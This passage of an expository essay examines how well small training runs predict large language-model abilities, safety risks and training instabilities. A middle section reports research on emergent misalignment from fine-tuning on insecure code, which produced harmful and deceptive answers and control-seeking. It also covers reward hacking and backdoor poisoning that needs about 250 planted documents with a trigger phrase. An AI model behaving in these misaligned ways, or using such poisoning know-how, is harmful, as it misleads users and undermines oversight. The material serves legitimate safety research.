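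Zhao and colleagues looked for the same split in real language models. Training many from scratch would have cost too much, so they took the already trained Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values, and trained it further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 5 percent MMLU questions, nearly all the models scored close to zero because they failed to answer in the right format. With 10 percent, some still scored near zero, while others scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. With over 20 percent, all of them scored at least 25 percent. The version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that score with only 10 percent MMLU questions.

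Larger models don't always give more consistent results across training runs. In another test, small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70 percent on sentences where the two rules give different answers. With six layers, most runs scored 100 percent, but some scored 0 because they had learned the word-order rule.

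A developer's frontier run is a single draw from the possible outcomes, so small runs might at best give the probability that it will succeed. It is not known whether frontier abilities vary this much, because Zhao and colleagues' tasks were artificial or involved retraining part of a small model, and no one can afford 80 frontier runs to find out.

### Precursors in models that fail the task

Even if every small model fails at a task, the models may still provide information about it, just as their losses helped in choosing training data.

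*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) introduces rBridge, a measure for reasoning tasks. The paper first shows why ordinary scores fail. As a model with 1 billion parameters trained on more text, its accuracy on MATH500, a set of difficult math problems, fluctuated and tended to fall, while models with 13 and 32 billion parameters improved steadily on the same text.

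Like Patel and colleagues' later measure, rBridge tests how well the small model predicts each token of the reasoning that a much stronger model writes out:

score for a token = −log(small model's probability) × weight

A token gets more weight when the stronger model was more confident about it. Koh and colleagues expect this to emphasize the steps that matter to the solution over layout and phrasing. They use the stronger model's written reasoning instead of the benchmark's official answers because it looks more like the text that models see in pretraining. This substitution lowered the small model's loss by 75 percent on average. Generating the reasoning costs under $10 per benchmark.

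The team tested rBridge on models with 1 billion and 13 billion parameters, trained on the same text. They saved a copy of each model every 250 billion tokens, up to 3,750 billion, and fitted a curve that predicts the large model's benchmark score from a measurement on the small one. The table gives averages over six benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and programming. R² measures how well the curve fits, and the error is for saved copies left out of the fitting.

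| Measurement on the small model | R² | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benchmark score | 0.30 | 3.7 |
| Number of wrong tokens | 0.38 | 3.4 |
| Loss on the official answer | 0.49 | 5.2 |
| Loss on the written reasoning | 0.87 | 1.5 |
| rBridge | 0.87 | 1.4 |

Counting wrong tokens, Schaeffer and colleagues' remedy for arithmetic, was hardly better than the ordinary score. Fine-tuning the small model on the task before testing it didn't help either, although earlier work had found that this can make abilities appear in smaller models. Almost all of the improvement came from using the written reasoning, and the weights added little. The results were similar when the target model had 32 billion parameters.

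These results are less impressive as forecasts than they look. Fitting the curve required scores from the large model's own run, so the results were not predictions about a model that had yet to be trained. Most of the held-out checkpoints fell between checkpoints used in the fit. Both models also improve as they train, so any good measure of progress in one will tend to track progress in the other.

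A harder test applied the fitted curve to a different dataset, using a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the new data to predict the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. The predictions were within 1.5 points on four benchmarks, but on a test of common sense the predicted score was 54 percent and the actual score was 45 percent. rBridge's predictions were also right about which dataset was better on all five benchmarks, though always choosing the original dataset would have been right on four. On MMLU Pro, one of the five, both large models scored about 10 percent, roughly what guessing would give, so the correct choice there means little.

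Koh and colleagues also ranked Magnusson and colleagues' 25 corpora using models with 4 million to 98 million parameters. rBridge reached a decision accuracy of about 80 percent and needed at least 100 times less compute than the best of five other measures. But this saving applies only to two fairly easy benchmarks and a target model with 1.2 billion parameters. Koh and colleagues left out MATH500 and MMLU Pro because the target model's scores on them were too noisy.

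Proxies below the threshold can therefore still be informative. For example, a developer can use a 1-billion-parameter model to measure progress toward solving mathematical problems that the model can't solve. But the developer has to know which problems to test and have good solutions to them, and also needs a model that already has the ability in order to establish how the measure relates to success. These conditions are easy to meet when the goal is to reproduce an ability that existing models have, but much harder when the ability would be new.

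### When equal loss means equal ability

Researchers can also forecast a large model's abilities in two steps. They first predict its loss from small runs, then predict that it will have the abilities that models with that loss usually have. This works only if models with equal loss have equal abilities, regardless of how they reached that loss.

Du and colleagues found that models with the same training corpus, tokenizer and architecture scored about the same on all twelve benchmarks if their losses were equal. This held even when one model was small and trained for a long time and the other was larger and trained for less time. According to Lourie and colleagues, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that loss corresponds to ability across changes in scale, hyperparameters, architecture and even the tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stays the same.

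The condition about data matters because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. If mathematics makes up 5 percent of the test text, a new dataset that lowers the loss on mathematics by 0.40 and raises it on everything else by 0.02 would hardly change the average (0.05 × 0.40 = 0.020 against 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019). Models trained on the old and new datasets would have nearly equal losses but very different mathematical ability. When the data is fixed, models of different sizes seem to learn different kinds of text in roughly the same order, so the average loss is a better guide to the loss on each kind.

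The correspondence between pretraining loss and downstream performance has exceptions. Du and colleagues mention work by Yi Tay and colleagues, which found that models with equal pretraining loss can perform differently after fine-tuning, depending on their architecture. Zhao and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with a strict correspondence. The pretraining losses of their 80 runs formed a single smooth cluster, but the MMLU results split into groups. The correspondence may hold for typical runs but fail for individual runs near a threshold.

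Even if loss corresponded exactly to ability, there could still be thresholds of loss at which abilities appear. A developer could infer an ability from the loss only at losses that some model trained on the same data has already reached, and a frontier run is usually meant to reach a lower loss.

### When larger models do worse

Performance can depart from a smooth curve in ways other than emergence. In *inverse scaling*, larger models do worse at a task than smaller ones. In *U-shaped scaling*, performance gets worse as models grow and then improves again.

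These patterns cause different problems for proxy runs. When an ability is emergent, small models all score near chance, so a careful researcher can see that the test is uninformative. When scaling is U-shaped, the small models show a clear trend in the wrong direction. If accuracy falls from 50 to 44 to 38 percent over three sizes, the natural forecast for the fourth is 32 percent, and nothing in the small runs indicates that it will be 55. Inverse scaling is easier to deal with if it continues, because the small runs then predict it correctly. But it means a developer can't assume that lower loss makes a model better at every task.

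Random variation can also produce a U-shape. Zhao and colleagues found sizes at which the average accuracy on a counting task fell as models grew, while the average of the successful runs kept rising. An invented example shows how this can happen if failed runs score zero:

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Score of successful runs | Average of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 80 | 48 |
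| Medium | 40% | 85 | 34 |
| Large | 70% | 90 | 63 |

Medium-sized models do worse on average than small ones because they learn the task less often, though those that learn it do it better. In the counting experiments, making the models wider sometimes worsened the average while making them deeper improved it, so the result can depend on how the researcher enlarges the model.

Irregular scaling appears to be common. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier study, by Lourie and others in 2025, which found that as few as 39 percent of tasks scale reliably. The other 61 percent are not necessarily emergent, since unreliable scaling also includes inverse and U-shaped curves and noise. Some of the irregularity probably comes from the experiments. Lourie and colleagues point out that the tuning problems in forecasts of loss also affect forecasts of benchmark scores, and that later training stages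 and the tests themselves add further problems. Better measures reduce the irregularity, but in their view don't eliminate it.

### River thresholds and model thresholds

Schumm's thresholds between straight, meandering and braided rivers resemble these breaks in one important way. Experiments that all lie on one side of a threshold may give perfectly regular results that still fail to predict what happens on the other side.

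A geologist can make a river braid in a tank only a few meters long, because the threshold for braiding depends on slope or stream power, and a small tank can be steep enough to cross it. For a language model, the threshold may depend on size itself, as it does for tasks that require a minimum number of layers. If so, a small proxy run can't cross it.

A threshold in loss lies between these cases, because a developer can lower a small model's loss by training it on more text, but the compute required soon becomes very large. In the earlier scaling-law example, a small model has an irreducible error of 1.7 and extra losses of 0.9 each from limited parameters and limited data, so no amount of data can bring its loss below 2.6. Reaching 2.2 with the least compute takes about 47 times the parameters and 47 times the data, or about 2,200 times the compute. A model only 8 times the original size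 can also reach 2.2, but it needs about 5,800 times the data and 47,000 times the compute, so using the smaller model no longer saves compute.

Geologists can also observe real braided and meandering rivers, so when a tank produces neither, they know that the experiment is missing something. A developer whose small models all fail at a task can know that the small runs are missing something only if some larger model has already succeeded.

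## Safety conclusions drawn from small models

Developers also need to know whether a training method makes a model behave harmfully, for example by deceiving its users. They hope to find no such behavior, but small models often lack it simply because they are too weak. A model that can't keep its statements consistent, for instance, can't sustain a deception, whatever data it was trained on.

If a small model becomes harmful after a certain kind of training, that one case shows that such training can produce harmful behavior. But a larger model may become harmful even if the small one doesn't, because the larger model has more abilities and learns more from the same text.

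A positive result from a small model can be much stronger evidence than a negative one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a new dataset will make a large model harmful. If it will, a small model trained on the same data has a 30 percent chance of showing the behavior. If it won't, the small model still has a 5 percent chance of looking harmful. A positive result then raises the developer's estimate from 50 to 86 percent, while a negative one lowers it only to 42 percent. The positive result is this informative only because false alarms are rare. If they happened 20 percent of the time, it would raise the estimate only to 60 percent.

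### A side effect that small models can miss

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o by training the finished model further on a small dataset of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this *emergent misalignment*. "Emergent" here means that the behavior was an unexpected side effect of training, not that it appears only in large models.

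Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and twelve open models of 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each open model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two random seeds. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and another language model graded each completion from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points lower the models scored when trained on insecure code rather than secure code. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

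| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

The other seven models showed no significant effect with either seed, and the smallest had differences near zero. A laboratory that tested insecure code only on models with 4 or 8 billion parameters would have found no problem. The choice of seed also mattered, since the first seed alone would have revealed the problem in two models and the second alone in five.

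Across all the models, including GPT-4o, the size of the effect correlated with the number of parameters (0.67), mostly because of the models above 200 billion. An earlier study by Dickson and colleagues covered only models from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones seemed slightly safer, although the trend was not statistically significant. Extending that trend to GPT-4o would have wrongly predicted that it was safer than the smaller models.

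Training data can matter more than model size. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned twelve models on reckless medical advice, all twelve became misaligned, though the effect still grew with size (correlation 0.90). They think medical advice has a stronger effect because it is closer in subject to test questions about safety and harm. Whether a small model reveals a problem that larger models would have therefore depends partly on which dataset researchers try.

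Some of the trend with size may come from the learning rates, which Schreiber and Goldstein set separately for each model by a rule of thumb. When they cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3 percent of the default, about three quarters of the misalignment disappeared, while the model still learned nearly all of the coding task. A small model could likewise look resistant to misalignment because its learning rate was too low.

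It is therefore unclear how much of the trend comes from size itself. The insecure code results still show that a negative finding in small models can be misleading.

### When the harmful result is an artifact

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's general abilities, and a grader may mistake the resulting errors for misalignment. If a fine-tuned model recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, it may have become more willing to cause harm, or it may no longer know the right dose. This mistake is more likely with small models because they know less to begin with. Researchers usually discard incoherent answers, but a wrong dose in a well-formed sentence passes that check.

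The measured misalignment rate also depends on which questions are asked and which model grades the answers. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues reported a rate of 20 percent on eight questions they had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which the rate changed substantially when a different language model graded the same answers.

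Domingues and colleagues built the EMERGE test to rule out several of these errors, and used it on eight open models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets. Its 3,202 items cover eight kinds of behavior, such as deception and discrimination. The test compares each model with itself before fine-tuning and measures lost ability separately. It leaves out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning data, because a model trained on bad medical advice that then gives bad medical advice has only learned its task. For twelve of the thirteen datasets, the team also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. These controls showed almost no misalignment, so neither the test questions nor fine-tuning itself can explain the harmful answers.

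An apparent fix for harmful behavior can also be an artifact of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to make the model harmless, and it stayed harmless when it was trained on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the answers similar in length, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could make the model harmful again. A developer who trusted the original result would have expected a small amount of safe data to protect a large model.

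### Counting harmful documents instead of measuring their share

Even a sound experiment gives the wrong forecast if the researcher scales the wrong quantity. One example comes from research on *data poisoning*, in which an attacker plants documents in a model's training text. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of that text. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption an attacker needs more documents as models grow, and eventually an unrealistic number.

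*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including all those with 7 or 13 billion parameters, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the rest trained on about 10 or 40. The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. They chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training.

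The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but did not work with 100. The table's last column shows how many documents a researcher would have predicted by starting from 250 in the smallest model and keeping their share of the text constant.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of text in 250 documents | Prediction from a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
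| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

The prediction for the largest model is more than 20 times too high, and the error would keep growing with larger runs. For a run on 15 trillion tokens, a constant share implies about 310,000 documents and a constant number implies 250, although nobody has published a test at that scale.

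The same mistake can make a small run falsely reassuring. Suppose the training data for the 13-billion-parameter model contains 250 planted documents, and a developer first trains a 600-million-parameter model on a proportionally smaller random sample of it. The sample would contain only about 12 of them, far too few to affect the small model. The developer would see no sign of the attack that later succeeds in the large model.

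The number may be constant because two effects cancel out. Larger models train on more ordinary text, which dilutes the planted documents, but they also need fewer examples to learn. If so, the balance could shift at larger scales. But the attack worked about equally well when Souly and colleagues trained the two smaller models on half or double the usual amount of text, which suggests that dilution matters little, at least over that fourfold range. The attack's success during fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion parameters also depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the number of ordinary ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

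Souly and colleagues suggest that the attack's success depends on how many training steps include planted documents, rather than on the number of documents. In experiments with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the attack needed more planted documents when many of them shared a batch. The small and large runs of the main experiment spread the documents thinly enough that the two quantities were nearly the same. A developer who tests poisoning in a small run therefore has to learn from experiments which quantity to preserve. An engineer testing a model ship faces a similar choice between the Froude and Reynolds numbers.

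Souly and colleagues studied simple behaviors and did not test whether they survive the safety training that normally follows pretraining. More complex behaviors might need more poisoned documents. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

### Safeguards that change with size

A safeguard that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who trained hidden behaviors into models, then tried to remove them with further training. The behaviors were more likely to persist in the larger models, so tests on small models alone would have overstated how well the further training worked in larger ones. Hubinger and colleagues did not introduce the behaviors during pretraining, however, so their result may not apply to behaviors learned from poisoned pretraining text.

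Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several models on text with and without material related to biological weapons. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. But all the models had 6.9 billion parameters, so the study can't show whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. O'Brien and colleagues call for experiments at other sizes.

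In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They filtered the training data in two ways, deleting either whole documents or only the medical tokens within them. They measured the effect by calculating how much less compute a model trained on unfiltered data would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered model did.

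Filtering documents and filtering tokens both became more effective as the models grew. An unfiltered model needed about 30 times less compute to match a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with filtered documents, and more than 7,000 times less to match one of the same size trained with filtered tokens. If data grows in proportion to model size, an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute would have about 21 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the series, so the exact factor is probably less reliable than the trend.

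Rathi and Radford could see this trend in the smaller models only by measuring loss. On medical exams, even the unfiltered ones were too weak to show whether filtering had made a difference.

It is uncertain whether filtering keeps improving in much larger models. A filter that misses 1 percent of the relevant documents leaves 100 out of 10,000, but 10,000 out of a million. If a fixed number of documents were enough to teach a dangerous ability, as with the gibberish, the filter would eventually fail. Medical or biological knowledge consists of many facts, so it probably takes far more text to learn. Still, Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn from the few examples the filter misses, which would reverse the trend.

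As models grew, restoring the medical knowledge took less fine-tuning relative to the compute used for pretraining. This relative amount fell fastest for a method that tries to remove knowledge after pretraining. In the largest models, undoing that method took one-thirteenth as many tokens as undoing token filtering. A comparison in small models alone would have understated the advantage of filtering.

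### The dispute over model organisms

Biologists use the term *model organism* for a species, such as the fruit fly, that they breed and study in the laboratory to learn about other species. AI safety researchers have borrowed the term for models they deliberately train to have a harmful trait. For example, Turner and colleagues built model organisms of emergent misalignment in 2025, and Rao and colleagues based their experiments on these models.

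Researchers deliberately train harmful traits into small models so that they can learn how to detect or correct those traits before a frontier model becomes harmful. Building such a model takes little compute. Schreiber and Goldstein's fine-tuning on code, for example, took only 43 training steps per model. Researchers also know what they changed and can train a matching control. They can test a detection method on a model known to have the trait.

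Critics object that models deliberately built to have a harmful trait are atypical. Researchers train them on a concentrated set of bad examples, whereas a harmful trait in a frontier model would more likely arise from long and varied training. The two models might give similar answers for different reasons, and a method that corrects one might not work on the other. The privacy studies that fine-tune a finished model on sensitive text have the same weakness.

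Schreiber and Goldstein's results partly support the critics. In their experiments with code, the models usually learned most of the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90 percent of the task performance. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. But in their experiments with medical advice, stopping early never avoided it at that level of performance, so overtraining can't be the whole explanation. Domingues and colleagues also cite a study that found emergent misalignment after *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in how training scores the model) in a production training process, which is closer to how a developer might cause the problem by accident.

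Currie and Levy's standard for laboratory animals is that unnatural preparation matters only if it alters the property under study. Applying this standard to AI models requires comparing models deliberately made harmful with models that became harmful without anyone intending it. A control model isn't enough, because it shows what the fine-tuning changed but not whether ordinary training would cause the same change.

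EMERGE suggests one way to compare deliberately built examples of misalignment with accidental ones. Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which of eight behaviors had increased. In earlier work they cite, models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice mostly gave harmful recommendations. A built example that shows the same pattern of behaviors as an accidental case would be a better stand-in than one that matches only its overall rate.

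Models in which researchers deliberately plant a trait are better for exposing weak safeguards than for certifying strong ones. A detection method that misses the planted trait has a flaw, but one that finds it may be responding to traces of how it was planted, which a frontier model with the same trait might not have. This limitation will apply until researchers can compare these models with more that developed such traits by accident.

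## Explaining what happened in a past run

Researchers also reproduce a large run's problems in small models to find out what caused them. The problem is usually a failure of training itself, in which the loss may diverge and stay high, or jump and then recover (a *spike*). Several teams have reported that settings that had worked in smaller models failed in large ones. Of the uses of small runs, this one is the closest to historical science, because a developer can't rerun the large model for every suspected cause.

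### Kon-Tiki experiments

In 1947, Thor Heyerdahl and a small crew sailed from Peru to Polynesia on the Kon-Tiki, a balsa raft. Heyerdahl believed that people from South America had first settled the islands by drifting there. The main objection was that ancient Peruvians had only balsa rafts, which seemed too flimsy for the voyage. The crew arrived safely, but anthropologists still rejected the theory because language, tools and explorers' records indicated that the settlers came from Asia.

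In *Kon-Tiki Experiments*, Novick, Currie and colleagues use the term for experiments that test whether a cause is *competent* to produce an effect, usually one that happened where nobody can experiment. They distinguish this from whether the cause existed and whether it was *responsible* in the case at hand. Historians already knew that the ancient Peruvians had rafts. Heyerdahl showed that such a raft could cross from Peru to Polynesia, but not that any ancient raft had done so.

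A later series of voyages had more success. To test whether Polynesians could have explored the Pacific deliberately, the anthropologist Ben Finney and his team built a double canoe, the Hokule'a, and in 1976 sailed it about 2,500 miles between Hawaii and Tahiti using traditional navigation. This voyage too showed only competence. But computer simulations made it look unlikely that drifting boats had settled so many islands, and other evidence already favored settlers from the west, so deliberate navigation became the better explanation.

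If the Kon-Tiki had sunk, that would have proved little, because a storm or bad luck could sink an adequate raft. Novick and colleagues note that failures are more informative where chance matters less. A researcher can largely rule out bad luck by repeating a small training run with many seeds. But if none of the runs fails, the suspected cause might still make a larger model fail.

### From a possible cause to the actual one

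A full explanation of a failed run needs three premises:

1. The suspected condition produces the failure in a small run.
2. The condition held in the large run before it failed.
3. No rival cause explains the failure as well.

Controlled comparisons support the first premise. The small model should fail with the condition and train normally without it. Its failure should also match the large model's, with the same internal quantities going wrong in the same order. The second premise depends on the large run's records. The third is the hardest to establish, because researchers can only rule out causes they have thought of.

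The researcher also needs reason to think the cause works the same way at both sizes. Novick and colleagues give an example from paleontology. Rocks more than 580 million years old contain what look like animal embryos, but dead marine embryos normally decompose in seawater within hours. Elizabeth Raff and colleagues kept sea urchin embryos in oxygen-free water with a chemical that suppresses decay. The youngest held their shape for three weeks, long enough for minerals to begin preserving them.

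To apply this result to ancient oceans, Raff and colleagues relied on evidence from outside the experiment. They argued that their chemical was a good substitute for the hydrogen sulfide in those oceans, and that early animals probably had the protective envelope that helped the sea urchin embryos survive. They also pointed to pyrite in the fossils as a sign of the right conditions.

Raff and colleagues mostly drew a *general projection*, that embryos sometimes survive long enough to fossilize. A *specific projection* would be that these fossils are embryos. Other scientists have since interpreted the fossils as giant bacteria, single-celled organisms or algae. If one of these interpretations is right, the specific projection is false, but the general one can still be true. Similarly, a small run may help show that a condition can make large runs diverge, even if something else caused the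 divergence the researcher set out to explain.

### Two failures reproduced in small models

*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu et al., 2023) reproduced two failures that other teams had seen in large runs. Both involve *logits*, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities or attention weights.

The first failure occurs in attention. To decide how much one token should draw on another, the model compares two lists of numbers, a *query* from the first token and a *key* from the second:

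attention logit = (query · key) / √(number of values in the query)

The model then gives each token a weight proportional to e raised to its logit. Logits of 2 and 1 produce weights of 73 and 27 percent, but logits of 20 and 10 give the first token more than 99.99 percent. If the logits grow very large, the model attends to a single token. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues had this problem with a 22-billion-parameter image model. They fixed it with *qk-layernorm*, which rescales the queries and keys before the model compares them.

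Wortsman and colleagues trained small language models at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. At high rates, even small models developed huge attention logits and diverged. Larger models diverged at lower rates, so a large model could fail at a rate that had been safe for a small one. Adding qk-layernorm prevented these failures, and a model with 1.2 billion parameters then trained successfully at a rate of 0.3.

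The logits grew in both the small runs and the large runs that failed. Raising the learning rate was a way to produce that growth in a small model, but the large runs did not necessarily have unusually high learning rates. The first premise therefore has to be about large logits, whatever made them large.

In another experiment, the team tested that premise more directly by forcing the largest attention logits in a 10-million-parameter model to a chosen value. The loss got worse at around 1,000. At 10,000, the model did worse than one with no layers, which predicts each token only from the one before it. Large logits can therefore do harm even when a high learning rate didn't cause them.

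Wortsman and colleagues also found that the logits grew because the queries and keys were getting larger, not because they were pointing in more similar directions. The team suspects that multiplying queries by keys makes the problem worse, since doubling both quadruples the logit. The logits still grew when the team changed how the model converts them into attention weights, so that step wasn't the cause.

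The second failure concerns the output logits, which the model converts into probabilities for the next token:

probability of a token = e^(its logit) / Z

Z is the sum of e^(logit) over all tokens. If every logit falls by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same, so the ordinary loss does nothing to stop the logits from drifting together. In a model with only 2.4 million parameters and a learning rate of 0.1, they became very negative toward the end of training and the run became unstable. The developers of Google's PaLM had met this problem at large scale and added a penalty, the *z-loss*:

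penalty = 0.0001 × (log Z)²

The z-loss penalty is negligible when log Z is 1, but if log Z drifts to −300, the penalty is 9, which is more than a typical small model's entire loss. Wortsman and colleagues found that without weight decay, the instability appeared at every model size they tested, and that the z-loss prevented it. Weight decay also helped the larger models. This failure therefore depended more on weight decay than on model size, although researchers first reported it in a large model.

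Other remedies helped less. A longer warm-up made models, especially larger ones, less sensitive to the learning rate. Even with μP, models needed qk-layernorm at high learning rates.

### How far small runs forecast the trouble

Wortsman and colleagues also tried to predict a failure. They recorded each model's largest attention logit after 2,000 of its 100,000 training steps, and noticed that every run with a value above 10,000 diverged. They fitted a curve to the smaller models and used it to predict that the next size in the series, 4.8 billion parameters, would pass 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained that model, it diverged, and its largest logit was close to the predicted value.

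This is better evidence than an explanation fitted to a past failure, because the forecast could have been wrong. But it is a single forecast, one step up in size, for models with the same recipe. The limit of 10,000 also came from that series, so other models may have a different limit.

The team then looked for trouble that nobody had documented well. AdamW divides each parameter's error signal, or *gradient*, by its typical size plus a small constant, ε:

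step ≈ learning rate × gradient / (typical gradient size + ε)

The usual value of ε is 10⁻⁸. This shortens the step by only 1 percent when the typical gradient is 10⁻⁶, but by half when it is 10⁻⁸. Gradients shrank as the models grew, reaching about 10⁻⁸ in the largest model at the highest learning rate. When the team reduced ε to 10⁻¹⁵ in a model with 4.8 billion parameters, the loss improved.

Neither method covers every kind of failure. Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence, while other researchers have linked sudden spikes to learning rates that are too high for the curvature of the loss. A small run that diverged slowly would not be a good reproduction of a large run that spiked and then recovered.

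### Logit growth on the way to Kimi K2

Attention logits caused problems again during the development of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the team first trained a smaller model, with 53 billion parameters and 9 billion active, using the Muon optimizer. The smaller model's largest attention logits quickly passed 1,000. In the team's experiments, this happened more often with Muon than with AdamW.

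Qk-layernorm was not an option, because Kimi K2 stores its keys in compressed form and does not fully reconstruct them when people use the model. The team also rejected a simple cap on the logits, since the queries and keys could keep growing behind it. Instead they developed QK-Clip, which checks each *attention head* (one of the parallel units that compute attention) after every training step. If a head's largest logit, S, exceeds 100, QK-Clip shrinks the weights that produce its queries and keys, in the simplest case by

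factor = √(100/S)

For a logit of 400, the factor is one half, because halving both the queries and the keys brings the logit back to 100. Only a few heads had exploding logits, so the method does not change the others.

In the main run, on 15.5 trillion tokens, the largest logits soon reached the cap of 100. They fell to a stable range after about 30 percent of the training steps, and the loss never spiked. The tendency seen in the smaller model was also present at full scale, but showing that the run would have failed without QK-Clip would require a full run without it.

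A model can work normally with large attention logits. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured values of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model that works well. Fine-tuning with AdamW, Muon or a new variant changed the largest value by no more than 1 percent. The paper attributes these values to a few dozen heads that direct most of their attention to one token. Wortsman and colleagues saw harm at 1,000, but they rescaled the queries and keys throughout a small model, so the two results are compatible. Growth in the logits during training may therefore be a better warning than a high value in a few heads.

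It is also unclear how much Muon contributed to the instability. *AdaMuon* (2025) reports the opposite pattern in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. At a learning rate of 0.001, AdamW produced several loss spikes while Muon remained stable. The models and settings are too different for this to refute the Kimi team's observation, but the choice of optimizer can't be the whole cause. *Musec* (2026) tries to stabilize Muon by limiting the momentum used to compute its steps, rather than limiting the attention weights. If this worked as well in very large models, a problem in the optimizer's steps might be causing the logits to grow.

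Researchers can sometimes rule out logit growth as an explanation by measuring it. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) examines why Muon helps some parts of a model more than others. One possible explanation was that Muon prevented the logits from exploding. The paper measured the logits in a small model and ruled this out for that size and design.

*Motif 3* (2026), a report on a model with 314 billion parameters, describes a different problem, in which a few internal values became extremely large as they passed through the model's 53 layers. The team traced this to a multiplier on each layer's output, which could be as high as 2, and gradually lowered its upper limit to 1 during training. Depth makes such a problem much worse. As a simplified example, if every layer enlarged a value by 10 percent, the value would grow 2.6-fold over 10 layers and about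 156-fold over 53. A shallow proxy would barely show the problem, but a researcher could test the explanation in a narrow model with just as many layers.

### Evidence from the large run

A log of the large run can show whether the suspected condition came before the failure. Attention logits may have caused the divergence if they started to climb thousands of steps before the loss did, but probably didn't if the loss rose first. If nobody logged the logits, a researcher can load checkpoints from before the failure, run them on some text and measure the logits.

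Researchers can also use saved copies to run short experiments on the large model itself. The best-known case is PaLM, which Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues described in 2022. The loss of the largest version, with 540 billion parameters, spiked about 20 times, although the loss of the smaller versions did not. Each time, the team restarted from a copy saved about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of text, and the spike did not return.

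The spikes seem to have required a combination of particular batches and a particular state of the model, which would be very hard to recreate in a small run. When the team trained on the skipped batches from a different saved copy of the model, they saw no spike, so bad text in those batches was not enough to cause one.

Such branches use little compute. If the full run takes 250,000 steps, a 500-step branch uses 0.2 percent of its compute. But a short branch can only test causes that act quickly. Testing a setting that does its damage over 50,000 steps would take a fifth of the full run's compute.

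### Comparisons inside a single run

A training run contains millions of documents, and researchers can compare those the model has trained on with those it hasn't. Pietro Lesci and colleagues used a *difference-in-differences* design to measure memorization this way. In an invented example, the model trains on one group of documents between two saved copies, while another group is held back:

| | Loss before | Loss after | Change |
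|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in training | 3.00 | 2.70 | −0.30 |
| Documents held back | 3.02 | 2.85 | −0.17 |

The model improved on both groups because it was learning about language in general. The extra improvement on the first group, 0.13, is the estimated effect of training on those documents. The estimate is right only if the model would otherwise have improved equally on both groups. König and colleagues point out that developers may remove duplicates from training and test documents in different ways, so the two groups can differ from the start.

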